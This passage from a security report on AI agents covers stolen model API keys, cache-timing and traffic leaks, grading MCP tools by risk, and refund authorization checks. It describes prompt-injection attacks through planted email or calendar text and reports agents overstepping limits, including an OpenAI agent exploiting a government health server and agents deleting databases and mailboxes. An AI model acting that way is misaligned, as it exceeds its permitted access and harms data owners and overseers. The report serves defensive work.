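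In the May case, the intruder used temporary credentials but created them with the long-term key. Another limit of short-lived credentials, then, is that they offer little protection while an old key that can issue more of them remains in a code repository. The shop has to delete the old keys and make sure the agent's identity cannot create new credentials.

The compromised identity in the May case evidently had far broader rights than a program needs to call a model. On Amazon's cloud, the permission for the shop's host could be as narrow as this:

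```json
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": "bedrock:InvokeModel",
  "Resource": "(one model in one region)"
}
```

If this were the identity's only permission, Amazon would refuse requests to submit a use-case form, create an administrator session, call a more expensive model, or call a model in another region. Providers can apply a separate quota in each region, as in Sysdig's calculation, so a region allowlist limits the total an intruder can spend.

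Companies that don't use AI models need such limits too. In several of the incidents Mandiant investigated, intruders turned on AI services that were switched off in the victim's account, according to Help Net Security. Sysdig warned in 2024 that the approval form is a "speed bump" and not a security mechanism. An organization-wide rule that blocks model services in accounts that don't need them protects better, because an intruder with full control of one account still can't change it.

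Allowlists also help detect small-scale theft. Crystal Morin of Sysdig told IT Brew that an attacker who uses few tokens may go unnoticed. One group that Google tracked tested stolen keys with requests too small to set off the victims' alerts. A refused call to an unlisted model or region is suspicious no matter how few tokens it contains.

Some endpoints require no credential. Techzine's *first large scale llmjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes an experiment in which Pillar Security set up honeypots, decoy servers that posed as exposed AI systems. The honeypots recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, or 972 a day. A company that runs its own model should therefore require authentication even for a test server, and keep the server off the public internet if only internal programs use it.

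### Stored prompts and outputs

The kettle email can remain with the model provider for 30 days or more, depending on the provider, the model and the settings. The shop should choose the shortest retention period that its work allows, and check which features it doesn't cover. The refund agent's host sends the whole conversation with every call, so the shop can turn off the provider's storage of responses for later reference. It is even safer not to send data that the task doesn't require, such as the customer's home address when the model is drafting an apology for a cracked kettle.

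The shop may also keep its own copies. Amazon Bedrock can save each prompt and answer in the account holder's storage, and in Sysdig's example the saved record contains both in full. Such records can help an investigation and may deter thieves. Sysdig found that intruders checked whether prompt logging was on, and that the developers of one proxy program used for shared access say it will not use an Amazon key with logging enabled. But the records also gather customers' emails in one place, where an intruder with broad cloud access can read them. The shop should limit who can open the records and set a date to delete them.

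Tenant separation reduces how much a single stolen key can expose. A tenant is a customer, department or application whose data must stay separate from that of others on the same system. If support and marketing have separate projects with separate keys, a stolen marketing key can't retrieve stored support conversations.

### Copying a model through its answers

In *model extraction*, an attacker sends many prompts to a model and trains another model on the answers. The new model copies some of the original's behaviour, but the attacker does not obtain the original's weights. If the endpoint also returns the probabilities of possible next tokens, each response reveals more about the original than the text alone would.

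An attacker who runs up a bill with model requests can also use the answers as training data. Under the assumptions above, 200,000 requests produce 100 million tokens of answers for $3,600, which the victim pays if the attacker uses a stolen key.

If the shop uses a standard commercial model, copying mainly harms the provider. The shop has more to lose if it has trained a model on its own support records, because the answers can reveal how it handles complaints and perhaps some of the records. The shop can withhold token probabilities, require an account and give each account a token budget. These measures make copying slower and more expensive, but an attacker with many accounts can divide the work among them. No token budget can prevent copying completely, because any useful answer can be used to train a copy.

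### What response times reveal

A prompt cache stores intermediate results called keys and values, so researchers call it a KV cache. A server that reuses these results starts its answer sooner. *CacheProbe* (2026) explains that an attacker can therefore measure the time to the first token to find out whether the beginning of a guessed prompt is cached.

*CacheSolidarity* (2026) describes how this can expose another user's prompt. The attacker uses a language model to write possible prompts, sends each one, and measures the response time. A fast response confirms a guess, which the attacker then extends. Suppose the attacker is another customer of the shop and knows that an email begins "The kettle from order", followed by four digits. Guessing the whole number takes up to 10,000 attempts, but guessing one digit at a time takes at most 40. Real caches often store several tokens as a block,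 which makes guessing harder. The attacker must also reproduce all the text before the secret, including the shop's instructions, which is easiest when using the same application as the victim.

In the simulation in *Governing the KV Cache* (2026), a response takes 5 milliseconds with a cached prompt and 50 without. The paper compares the attacker's list of response times with the victim's using the Pearson correlation, which subtracts each list's average first. Simple cosine similarity would fail here because it would give a perfect score to a list of all 5s (everything cached) and a list of all 50s (nothing cached), since the two lists are proportional.

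Response times are much noisier on a busy server than in a simulation with two fixed times. *CacheSolidarity* finds that the leak's strength depends on the length of the shared text, the model's size, the load and the hardware. But *Mirage* (2026) cites an audit of commercial APIs which showed that outsiders could tell from the timing when a service reused a cached prompt.

Giving each user a separate cache stops this leak between users but also removes the savings from shared text, as *Mirage* notes. At Anthropic's prices for Opus 5.5, 10,000 tokens of instructions cost 4 cents without a cache, 5 cents to write to a five-minute cache, and 0.2 cents to read from it. With separate caches, the shop pays the write price again for each customer. *CacheSolidarity* and similar systems try to share only the harmless parts.

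The shop can do something similar by using Anthropic's option to mark which parts of a prompt to cache. If it marks only its fixed instructions, all customers benefit from the caching and no email enters the prompt cache. With Anthropic's automatic caching, the cached part grows with the conversation and would include the email. Separation also has to hold at every layer. If a gateway sends several companies' calls through one provider account, those companies share a cache even when the provider separates caches by account.

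### What encrypted traffic reveals

Many applications stream a model's answer, sending it in small pieces as the model writes it. Encryption hides the words but not the size and timing of the network packets that carry them. Someone who can observe the connection, such as an internet provider, can record both. *NetEcho* (2025) explains how an observer can use packet lengths to estimate token lengths, then try to infer the text from them.

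Identifying only the topic is easier. *Whisper Leak* (2025) tests whether an observer can pick out questions about the legality of money laundering. The researchers used a language model to generate 100 versions of the question, then sent each version 100 times to the model they were testing. They trained and validated a classifier on 80 versions, kept 20 for testing, and used 11,716 unrelated questions as background. A large background matters because the target topic is usually rare. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary questions would produce about 117 false alarms from the background set.

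*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) measures which traffic features reveal information about prompts. An attack using only timing identified a prompt's category with 55.40% accuracy. If there were six equally common categories, as in one of the paper's comparisons, guessing would be right about 17% of the time. Removing packet sizes from the full set of features reduced accuracy by 8.34 percentage points, and removing timing reduced it by 7.26.

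The shop can turn streaming off, because its staff don't need to watch a draft appear word by word. An observer can then no longer see the sequence of small packets, but can still record the total size and the delay. The total size may still reveal something on its own. Removing it from the benchmark made almost no difference, but only because packet sizes and timing already contained the same information. Services that need streaming can group tokens together or add random padding, which slows responses or uses more bandwidth.

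Companies that handle medical or legal questions have more reason to worry about these leaks than a shop that sells kettles. The evidence for both kinds of leak comes from experiments, whereas stolen keys have already led to million-dollar bills, so most companies should secure their keys and set spending limits first.

### Flaws in inference servers and gateways

An inference server is the program that loads a model and answers requests. Like other network software, it can have bugs that let an attacker run commands on the machine by sending a specially written request. A call to a vulnerable server is therefore not read-mostly, even if the model has no tools, because the request can do damage through the server program without relying on the model's output.

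CrowdStrike saw attackers try to exploit such flaws on its honeypots. One attack included a malicious MCP configuration that would read environment variables, where programs often keep passwords, and send them to an outside address. In another case, an attacker exploited a flaw in a customer's AI server software to install a cryptocurrency miner.

Gateways can have similar flaws. Help Net Security reports that an intruder exploited a vulnerability (CVE-2026-40217) in a LiteLLM gateway, which routes requests to AI models, to turn ordinary access keys into administrator credentials. Administrators can typically change a gateway's budgets and allowlists, so a company that relies on these limits needs to patch the gateway as urgently as the inference server.

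The time available for patching is short. CrowdStrike found that, for vulnerabilities with a published working demonstration, 88% of the exploitation it observed in the first half of 2026 came within 48 hours of publication. Monthly updates would come too late for nearly all of these attacks. The company needs a list of its servers and gateways with their versions, a person who receives the security notices, and permission to take a server offline until a patch is ready. If the server's environment contains no payment or database passwords, an intruder who gets in before the patch will find less to steal. A company that only rents models leaves the inference server to the provider, but must still patch its own gateway.

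### Why these controls cannot authorize a refund

Once the agent has its tools back, a customer might write, "Please also refund order 7740." The shop should probably pay if the customer placed that order and the goods arrived broken, but the payment would be theft if the order belongs to somebody else. The customer's message and the model's request to `issue_refund` are the same in both cases.

A content filter, which checks prompts or outputs for forbidden material, therefore cannot use that text to tell the two apart. It may catch a crude prompt injection, but a filter strict enough to block this sentence would also block honest customers. The answer depends on facts in the shop's records and rules: who placed the order, whether the shop has already refunded it, and how much the staff member may approve.

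A token budget is no better at preventing dishonest refunds, because they take about as many tokens as honest ones. Under the assumptions above, each refund run uses 10,000 tokens, so the daily budget of 10 million tokens allows 1,000 runs. At 80 euros each, the agent could pay out 80,000 euros while spending only $72 on the model. A budget low enough to keep refunds to a safe amount would leave most customers without a reply.

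The model endpoint is also the wrong place to decide whether to allow a refund, because the call that pays the refund never reaches it. The host or the payment service has to refuse that call.

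## Grading tools by what they can change or reveal

The refund agent's inventory divides its tool calls into reads, writes and disclosures. These categories are enough to find the calls, but not to decide how closely to guard each tool. For example, `get_weather` and `list_users`, two example tools in the Model Context Protocol specification, are both reads. `get_weather` takes a location and returns the temperature there. `list_users` takes no arguments and returns the ID, name and email address of every user, so one call could put a shop's whole customer list into the model's input.

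Writes vary just as much. A tool that adds an internal note to a support ticket is a write, and so is `issue_refund`. If the host requires a person to approve every write but lets every read through, staff will spend much of their time approving notes, and nobody will review a call to `list_users`.

### Six questions for each tool

A more useful grade consists of six separate answers.

| Question | Best answer | Worst answer |
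|---|---|---|
| Does the tool write? | It changes nothing outside the model service | It changes records, files or money, or sends messages |
| Can someone reverse the write? | The shop can, alone and at once | Nobody can |
| Is a repeat harmless? | A second identical call has no further effect | Each call adds to the effect |
| Can it reach outside parties? | No | It sends data to a recipient the model chooses, or brings in text that a stranger wrote |
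| What data can it read? | Public data only | Customers' records, passwords or keys |
| How much can one call affect? | One record, or a few euros | Every record, or the whole balance |

The reviewer should grade a tool by the worst call that the tool and its credential permit, even if the typical call is much milder. `get_order` normally looks up the order mentioned in the customer's email, but if its database account can read every order, the grade is "any order". Narrowing the account's access improves the grade without changing the tool's code. If the reviewer can't determine a grade, the tool should get the worst one until somebody produces evidence for a better one.

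Adding the answers up into a single score would hide which protections each tool needs. The documentation of Nuxt, a framework for building websites, has an example tool called `delete-user`. Deleting the same account twice has the same effect as deleting it once, so a host can safely repeat the call after a network fault, but the first call may destroy data for good. With `issue_refund`, the shop has some chance of recovering a mistaken first payment, but a repeat pays out another 80 euros. The two tools might get the same score, but the deletion needs a check before the first call, and the refund also needs protection against a second one, such as a unique key that lets the payment service recognise a repeat.

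The answer to the last question should be a number where possible. Stein, whose download figures show the growth in tools that can act, also grades the stakes of each tool. He uses O\*NET, a database of occupations that rates the impact of a worker's decisions from 0 to 100. A tool counts as high-stakes if it supports an occupation that scores above 75, and as medium-stakes if the score is between 50 and 75. This makes sense for comparing thousands of tools, but a shop has better information about its own. A tool that can refund 10 euros and one that can refund 10,000 support the same occupation, so they would get the same score. The shop should count the euros, records or recipients that one call can affect. It also needs a limit on the total, because many small refunds can add up.

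Grades can easily end up attached to the wrong tool. Model Context Protocol notes that two servers may each offer a tool called `search`, and that the name a server gives itself may not be unique either. The shop should therefore file each grade under the tool's name and an identifier the shop controls, such as the server's address. It should also regrade a tool when its code, its credential or the server's tool list changes.

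### The four hints in MCP

MCP has a partial version of these grades. Since March 2025, a server has been able to attach *annotations* to a tool's definition, including four true-or-false hints about how the tool behaves.

| Hint | Meaning if true | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | False |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may make destructive updates; if false, it only adds | True |
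| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no additional effect | False |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool interacts with an open world of external entities | True |

According to the Model Context Protocol's C# documentation, the destructive and idempotent hints are meaningful only when `readOnlyHint` is false. The defaults are all pessimistic, so a client should assume that a tool with no annotations may write or destroy data, do more damage if called again, and reach outside parties.

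No hint covers two of the six questions: what data the tool can read and how much one call can affect. `readOnlyHint: true` could be correct for both `list_users` and `get_weather`.

MCP's `destructiveHint` also doesn't reliably show whether an action can be reversed. A refund adds a payment and deletes nothing, so the author of the payment server could honestly set the hint to false. A client that warns users only about destructive calls would then make the 80-euro refund without a warning. Sending an email is similar, since it adds a message that nobody can reliably take back. Overwriting a document is destructive by MCP's definition, but easy to reverse if the system keeps old versions.

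The value of `openWorldHint` depends on what someone counts as external. The mail server belongs to the shop, so the tool's author might describe `read_email` as working in a closed domain, even though anyone can write to the support address. In a March 2026 blog post, Model Context Protocol's maintainers say that "external" could mean anything beyond a company's network or anything beyond one computer. They consider it safest to treat whatever counts as external for a given tool as a possible source of untrusted content.

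### What the hints can and cannot do

A server's author can set false hints, so the specification requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Model Context Protocol's TypeScript reference page, *ToolAnnotationsSchema*, adds that clients should never base decisions about using a tool on annotations from an untrusted server.

The rule came out of a disagreement during the review of the original proposal. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, wondered what a client could do with information it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, even the tool's display title. The specification kept the annotations, labeled them all as hints, and let each client decide how much weight to give them.

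Because of the defaults, a cautious client loses very little by following Hosmer's rule. It already assumes that a tool is destructive, so a warning from an untrusted server changes nothing, and it has no reason to accept that server's claim that a tool is harmless. Ignoring all four hints and applying the defaults gives the same result as accepting only the warnings.

A client can act on hints from a trusted server. The March 2026 post describes one that skips the confirmation for a read-only tool but lists the files before a tool deletes them. A company can also feed these hints into a policy engine, software that decides whether to allow each call. Some mistakes in the hints are acceptable if the engine checks them against other information.

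In practice, many servers have no annotations, and clients differ in how strictly they apply the defaults. At the time of the post, no MCP client let users filter tools by their annotations or showed the annotations when asking for approval. The closest feature in production was GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17% of users had turned on. Most clients also treated every installed server as trusted. Because clients connect only to servers the user has installed, the rule about untrusted servers has almost no effect.

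The maintainers acknowledge that hints don't help a model resist prompt injection, since hints are fixed descriptions of a tool. A server can also set `readOnlyHint: true` and still delete the user's files. To guarantee that a tool can't send data out, a company should use network controls or a sandbox, a restricted environment for running code. The maintainers suggest asking whether a proposed annotation is a hint or a contract. If its value depends on its being true, it belongs in the software that enforces permissions.

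More annotations may follow. Five proposals were open in March 2026, including one from GitHub and OpenAI for marking how trustworthy and how sensitive data is. Model Context Protocol's page for the annotations working group lists six. The group is also considering annotations on a tool's results, which could help with `read_email`, since it may return one message from a colleague and the next from a stranger.

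### A fetch that carries secrets out

A web-fetch tool doesn't modify anything in the ordinary sense, so its author can truthfully mark it read-only. But the URL it requests can carry private data to whoever runs the site, as in OpenAI's example of a URL containing a customer's email address.

A client that skips confirmation for read-only tools would let such a call through. The correct value of `openWorldHint` here is "true", but the March post suggests that clients respond to that hint by scrutinising the tool's output, and the secret is in the input. Model Context Protocol also recommends showing the user a tool's arguments before the call, which fits this problem better.

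The question about outside parties should therefore cover what the model can write into the arguments and who receives them. A weather tool with a free-text `location` can leak a customer's name too, but only to the company that runs the weather service. A fetch tool is worse because the model also chooses the recipient, and an attacker can influence that choice by planting text. A tool whose only argument is a country from a fixed list can hardly leak anything in one call.

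Others may be able to read a tool call's arguments even when the recipient is well chosen. MCP lets a server mark certain arguments for copying into the HTTP headers, alongside the tool's name, where proxies along the way can read them. The specification advises against marking passwords, access tokens or personal data this way. A reviewer can find marked arguments by looking for `x-mcp-header` in the tool's definition.

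### Tools that depend on their argument

The specification's example of header copying is a tool called `execute_sql`, which runs commands on a database in the SQL language. It has two arguments, a region and a query. The query is free text, so these are all valid calls to the same tool:

| Query | Effect |
|---|---|
| `SELECT total FROM orders WHERE id = 7731` | Reads one amount |
| `SELECT * FROM customers` | Reads every customer's record |
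| `DELETE FROM orders WHERE id = 7731` | Deletes one order |
| `DELETE FROM orders` | Deletes every order |

No single grade fits all four queries, and a grade based on the first would be dangerously wrong for the last. In the specification's example, the region is the only argument that goes into the headers, so a proxy that reads only the headers would get the same tool name and region for all four.

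Having the database limit what an account can do is better than blocking queries that begin with `DELETE`, because some databases let a `SELECT` call a stored function that changes data. If the account can only read the `orders` table, the worst a call can do is read every order. The shop could also replace `execute_sql` with narrow tools such as `get_order`, where the program writes the query and the model supplies only an order number.

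A shell tool, which runs operating-system commands, has the same problem with fewer natural limits. One command lists the files in a folder, another deletes them, and a third uploads them to a stranger's server. Unless something outside the tool restricts it, it should be graded with the worst answer to every question. Stein's category of general-purpose tools is a reasonable first list to treat this way.

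### Tools that become dangerous together

Some combinations of tools are more dangerous than any of the tools alone. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, named one such combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. If one session has all three, an attacker can plant instructions in the untrusted content that get the model to read the private data and send it out.

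The Model Context Protocol (MCP) maintainers describe a demonstration that used a malicious description in a Google Calendar event, an MCP server for the calendar, and a tool that ran code on the user's computer. They call the code tool the "linchpin" because a single planted instruction could make any agent with an unrestricted shell leak data. Since users routinely combine tools from several servers, including ones that look harmless on their own, such as a calendar server, the maintainers treat the risk as a property of the session.

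An agent can leak private data without an attacker. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer who asks an agent to copy a configuration file from another project, then asks it to publish the new project on GitHub. If the file contains a private key for an online service, the agent publishes the key too. The researchers observed this with Claude 4.5 Haiku. Private data and an outbound channel were enough to cause the leak, without any planted text.

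An attacker can also steal money with only two parts. For example, an instruction in a customer's email can cause a refund to the wrong person. No customer data leaves the shop, so a check for the trifecta alone would miss the theft. The reviewer should look for the trifecta, for untrusted text combined with any harmful write, and for private data combined with any outbound channel.

The reviewer can work out the session grade from the grades of the individual tools. They list which tools read private data, which bring in outside text, which send something out and which make harmful writes, then look for the combinations above. Adding one tool can change the grade for the whole session. For example, if the shop gave its agent a tool for replying to customers, `get_order` would become riskier even though its code and credential hadn't changed.

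### A read that became a government incident

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into non-public files on a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The company admitted this in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), which says OpenAI's models accessed Australian government websites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation.

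The task was ordinary research. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful*, the model was looking up government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents the government released to parliament. Early on 19 June, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then turned to the Medicare site, where it found a way to make the server run instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of the server's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created and read back a small test file.

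*OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. The only server change listed in OpenAI's first notification was the test file. The incident still led to a government taskforce and a review by several agencies. The breach changed almost nothing, and the harm came mainly from what the agent could read.

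A reviewer who asked "What data can it read?" about the worst possible call would have caught this. The answer "public web pages" understates the access of a research agent that can write its own requests and send them to any website, because the agent can read whatever a server returns, including data returned because of a flaw. The question about outside parties raises the same concern, since those requests go to other people's computers. Labeling the tool "read" would have made it look safe, but the label would have been wrong because the agent used the same route to create a file.

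TechRadar describes a related case involving a website about the history of fires in the national parks of New South Wales. A model researching wildfire statistics sent crafted queries to the site and inferred information about the structure of its database that the operators hadn't meant to expose. This is the `execute_sql` problem on somebody else's system. The site was open to the public, but the wording of a query determined what the site revealed.

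### Deleted databases and a deleted mailbox

Stein reports that mistakes by agents in production have deleted live databases and, in other cases, exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records. He attributes the incidents to the agents' tools, which let them send emails, execute code and modify databases. An agent with only reasoning tools might make the same mistake, but it could not delete anything.

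Adam and colleagues cite a social-media post from early 2026 reporting that the agent OpenClaw deleted the emails of Meta's head of AI safety and alignment. The post is weak evidence of what went wrong, and the model may have misunderstood an instruction or ignored one. For grading, the cause matters less than the fact that the agent had a tool that could delete a large number of messages.

A read-or-write label would have correctly classed these tools as write tools, but it would have grouped them with every tool that edits a draft or adds a note. Asking whether a change can be reversed and how large it can be separates them. A tool that moves one message to a trash folder makes a small, reversible change, while a tool that permanently deletes everything matching a search makes an irreversible change that could be very large.

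Whether a change to a database can be reversed depends on the backups. If the company has a backup from an hour ago and has practised restoring it, it loses up to an hour of data after a deletion, plus the time to recover. Backups that the agent's own credential can delete shouldn't count, because the same mistake could remove them too.

### Finding a tool's effects in its code

Tool descriptions can be wrong, and reading the code of every tool takes a long time. The Brown researchers propose automating part of that review. They call their system a hybrid approach; this report calls it Haven, after the name of the paper's file.

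The main example is a tool called `write_file`, which is described only as writing content to a file. It does that, but it also sends the tool's name and the length of the content to a metrics service. Even this may be too much for a company with secret source code to disclose.

Haven first runs a *static analysis*, which examines every path through a program's code without running it. It looks for calls to known library functions that write files or open network connections. The researchers chose these functions over the operating system's basic `write` because `write` can send data to a file, a network connection or another program. If a tool bypasses the known functions, the analysis should reject it or assume a very broad effect.

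The result is a *synopsis*, a short list of which inputs can lead to which effects. For `write_file`, it shows that the path and the content can affect a file write, and that the content can also affect a network write. The network write entry exposes the hidden metrics. This entry is also cautious, because it doesn't distinguish between sending a file's length and sending the file itself.

A synopsis isn't enough to tell whether a particular write is acceptable. The analysis shows only that the tool writes to whatever path it receives, which could be the project folder or a system file. Haven therefore relies on the tool's developer to wrap each risky operation in a small sandbox, which checks the actual path or web domain just before the operation runs. The client sends the sandbox's rules with each call. A second analysis checks that the developer has wrapped every such operation and that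 the code can't alter the rules before they reach the sandbox.

The client often doesn't have the tool's code, because the tool is proprietary or runs on another company's server. The developer then runs the analysis, and the server sends the synopsis when the client connects. The client needs proof that the running program matches the analysed code. For this, the paper proposes *remote attestation*, in which special hardware in the server certifies which software is running. The prototype consists of the analyser, the sandbox library and a modified client, and the paper lists attestation among the things a full system would still need. Without attestation, a client should trust a synopsis from an unknown server about as much as an MCP hint.

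The researchers tested the prototype on an existing MCP server for software development, written in Rust. They recorded sessions with Claude models for three scenarios and replayed them under four kinds of protection. Each scenario had one version in which the agent did what the user wanted and one in which something went wrong. In the first scenario, the agent saved a key in the wrong folder. The second involved the hidden metrics, which the researchers had added to the server. The third involved the leak through GitHub.

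| Protection | Wanted sessions allowed | Harmful sessions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| One sandbox around the whole server | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Static analysis only | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Haven | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The static analysis blocked all three harmful sessions by itself, and the small sandboxes allowed the one legitimate session that it had refused. The single large sandbox made the right decision in three of six cases, the same number as no protection, because its fixed rules couldn't account for what the user wanted or whether the data was secret.

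The researchers demonstrated the analysis on six cases they designed themselves, and they call the results preliminary. The test also assumed that a correct policy already existed for each request, including whether the session contained sensitive data, which may be the hardest part in practice. Many tool servers use Python or JavaScript, where the researchers expect the analysis to be less certain and to refuse more legitimate calls.

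For the shop, the main limit is that the analysis stops where the tool's own code ends. It can't follow a shell command, a database query or a request to a web service. If applied to `issue_refund`, it would show that the order number and the amount go into a network request. It might show much the same for a tool that only looks up a refund's status. The payment service determines whether 80 euros leave the account, whether anyone can get them back, and what happens if the call is repeated. Haven can help with the questions about outside parties and hidden writes, but the reviewer has to answer the rest from the payment service's documentation and a trial run.

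### Grades for the refund agent

The grades below assume that the mailbox credential can read every support message and that the database account can read every order but change none. They also assume that the payment service rejects any refund larger than the order's price. Without that limit, one refund call could pay out up to the full balance of the shop's account.

| Tool | Writes? | Reversible? | Repeat harmless? | Outside parties | Data it can read | Most one call can affect |
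|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `read_email` | No | Nothing to reverse | Yes | Brings in a stranger's text | Any support message | One message |
| `get_order` | No | Nothing to reverse | Yes | None | Any customer's order | One order |
| Web search | No | Nobody can recall a query | Mostly; it sends the same query again | Sends a query to Anthropic's search; brings in text from the web | Public pages | Any customer details that fit in a query |
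| `issue_refund` | Yes | Only if the payment service or the customer cooperates | No; it can pay twice | Sends money to a customer's card | Only whether the refund succeeded | The full price of any one order |
| Display of the final report | No | Nobody can recall the data | Mostly; it sends the same data again | Sends data to any address in the text, unless the page blocks outside images | Nothing new | Any customer details that fit in the image addresses |
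| All of these in one session | Yes | Refunds sometimes, disclosures never | No | Both directions | Support messages and orders | A stranger's email can trigger a wrong refund or a leak of order data |

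## Deciding whether a tool call may run

Whether a refund may go ahead depends on who the agent is acting for and which text supplied the order number and amount, as well as on a valid credential. Surapani and colleagues argue that a check on a tool call has to use two separate graphs. The delegation graph records who passed authority to whom, in this case from the staff member to the agent to the payment service. The provenance graph records where each piece of information came from.

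### Whose authority the call uses

Suppose the staff member who opens ticket 5512 may refund up to 200 euros per order, and her manager up to 1,000. The shop could give the agent's host a shared service account, the staff member's own token, or a short-lived token for this one ticket.

With a shared service account, the host uses the same credential for every ticket. That credential must permit the largest refund anyone may make, which is 1,000 euros. The payment service can't apply the 200-euro limit because it can't identify who started the run. If a sentence in the email leads the model to request 900 euros, the shared account makes the agent a confused deputy, and the payment service pays a refund that neither the customer nor the staff member may issue.

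When the agent uses the staff member's own token, the payment service can identify her and refuses anything above 200 euros. But the token also gives the agent her other rights, such as refunding any customer's order, and it may last as long as her login. Text planted in an email can make the agent use any of those rights, although she only asked it to handle one ticket.

A delegated token can be much narrower:

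```json
{
  "agent": "support-agent",
  "on_behalf_of": "staff member 14",
  "ticket": "5512",
  "customer": "2093",
  "allowed": ["read_email", "get_order", "issue_refund"],
  "max_refund_eur": 200,
  "expires_in_minutes": 10
}
```

This token can't specify order 7731 because, at the start of the run, the order number appears only in the customer's email. It can specify the customer if the help desk identified them from a login rather than from the email's sender line, which anyone can forge. Once the host has the order record, it can exchange the token for one that covers only that order.

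The table shows what happens to three planted requests, assuming that the payment service enforces the credential's limits but doesn't compare refunds with prices.

| Planted request | Shared service account | Staff member's token | Token for ticket 5512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 euros on order 7731 | Paid | Refused | Refused |
| 80 euros on another customer's order | Paid | Paid | Refused |
| 150 euros on order 7731, which cost 80 | Paid | Paid | Paid |

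*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) surveys several ways to build such tokens. In some systems, a model selects the permissions that seem to match the task, so a bad match can give the agent too much access. Others use *attenuation*, which lets anyone who passes a token on add restrictions but cryptographically prevents them from removing any. OAuth 2.1, the authorization standard that MCP uses, has only coarse permissions. It can allow an agent to issue refunds, but setting a limit for one ticket requires an additional mechanism.

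The agent doesn't need to hold the token. In SUDP, one of the systems in the survey, a separate program called a custodian keeps the credentials. The user approves a standard description of an operation, and the custodian carries out only the operation that matches it. An attacker who controls the agent has no credential to steal, but can still propose bad operations.

### An email that asks for 800 euros

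Even the narrow token would pay 150 euros for an 80-euro kettle, so the shop also needs a rule about refunds. To make the rule do more work, suppose the shop has added a `destination` argument to `issue_refund` for customers whose cards have expired, and has raised the token's limit to 1,000 euros. The customer now writes, "The kettle from order 7731 arrived cracked. Please refund 800 euros to my new account," and gives an account number. The model writes this request:

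```json
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "arguments": {
    "order_id": "7731",
    "amount": 800,
    "currency": "EUR",
    "destination": "(new account)"
  }
}
```

Before sending anything to the payment service, the host applies this rule:

```
allow issue_refund when
    amount > 0 and amount <= price of the order
    and destination == original payment method
    and earlier refunds on the order == 0
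otherwise refuse
```

| Check | In the request | In the shop's records | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the order exist? | 7731 | One kettle, 80 euros | Yes |
| Is the amount within the price? | 800 | 80 | No |
| Is the destination the original payment method? | New account | Card ending 4417 | No |
| Is this the first refund? | | No earlier refund | Yes |

The host refuses the request because it fails two conditions, either of which would have been enough. If the refund requested in the email had been 80 euros, the host would still have refused it because of the new account. If the email had contained requests for two refunds of 80 euros to the original card, the host would have refused the second.

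The checking code has to read the price, card and refund history directly from the shop's records, not from the conversation, which includes the email and so could contain a false price, such as 800 euros for the kettle. The code must also reserve the refund in the same step as the check. Otherwise, it could check two simultaneous requests, find no earlier refund for either, and allow both.

### A refund that passes every check

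Now suppose the kettle arrived in perfect condition. The customer lies about a crack and asks for 80 euros back on the original card. The amount equals the price, the card matches and there is no earlier refund, so the host pays. The email doesn't need a planted instruction, because the false claim alone may lead the model to request the refund.

A stricter version of this rule wouldn't help, since the order record doesn't include the kettle's condition. The shop needs a photograph, the returned kettle or a person's judgement. The rule does limit the damage, because a dishonest customer can get back no more than they paid. Many such refunds can still add up, so the shop also needs the limit on total refunds mentioned earlier. Surapani and colleagues call such limits "aggregation bounds" and consider them one of the main unsolved problems in authorizing agents.

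### Checking the tool and its arguments

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a program that sits between an agent and its tools and compares each request with a list of rules. Each rule names a tool, sets conditions on its arguments and either allows or forbids the call. Once the host knows the order, a rule for the refund could be:

```
allow issue_refund when
    order_id == "7731" and amount <= 80
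    and destination == "card ending 4417"
```

When an agent requests a tool call, Progent checks the rules for that tool, trying the forbidding rules before the allowing ones, and applies the first whose conditions hold. If none matches, it blocks the call. By default, it then sends the model an error message with the reason, so the agent can try another way to continue the task. No language model takes part in this check, so the same request and rules always give the same result.

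Progent's conditions can use only the call's arguments and fixed values, so they cannot look up what an order cost. The rule for this ticket would have to contain the number 80. Progent has a language model write the first rules from the user's task and the list of tools, before the agent has read any outside text. The model can propose new rules as the agent learns more.

By then, the model may have read the malicious email. Progent therefore compares the old and new rules using an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions. If *A(P)* is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, the new policy *P′* takes effect automatically only if

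*A(P′)* ⊆ *A(P)*

Progent applies a policy change without approval only if the old policy already allowed every call that the new one allows. If the model lowers the refund limit from 80 to 50 euros, the solver finds no newly permitted call, and Progent applies the change. If the model instead raises the limit to 800, the solver finds one, such as a refund of 81 euros, and the change has to wait for approval.

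This works best when the user's request is specific. "Handle ticket 5512" doesn't specify an order or amount. If the initial policy omits `issue_refund`, every legitimate refund needs an approved policy change, but if it allows `issue_refund` with any arguments, the 800-euro refund goes through. Shi and colleagues also state that Progent can't stop attacks that stay within the permissions the task needs. The undeserved 80-euro refund is one of these attacks.

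### Tracking where the data came from

The 800-euro request would be suspicious even without the order record, because the amount and the account number came from a stranger. FIDES, a system by Costa, Köpf and colleagues, attaches two labels to data. One records whether the source is trusted, and the other records who may receive the data. An untrusted email makes any prompt that contains it untrusted, and FIDES forbids consequential calls based on that prompt. It also forbids sending confidential data to anyone who isn't allowed to receive it.

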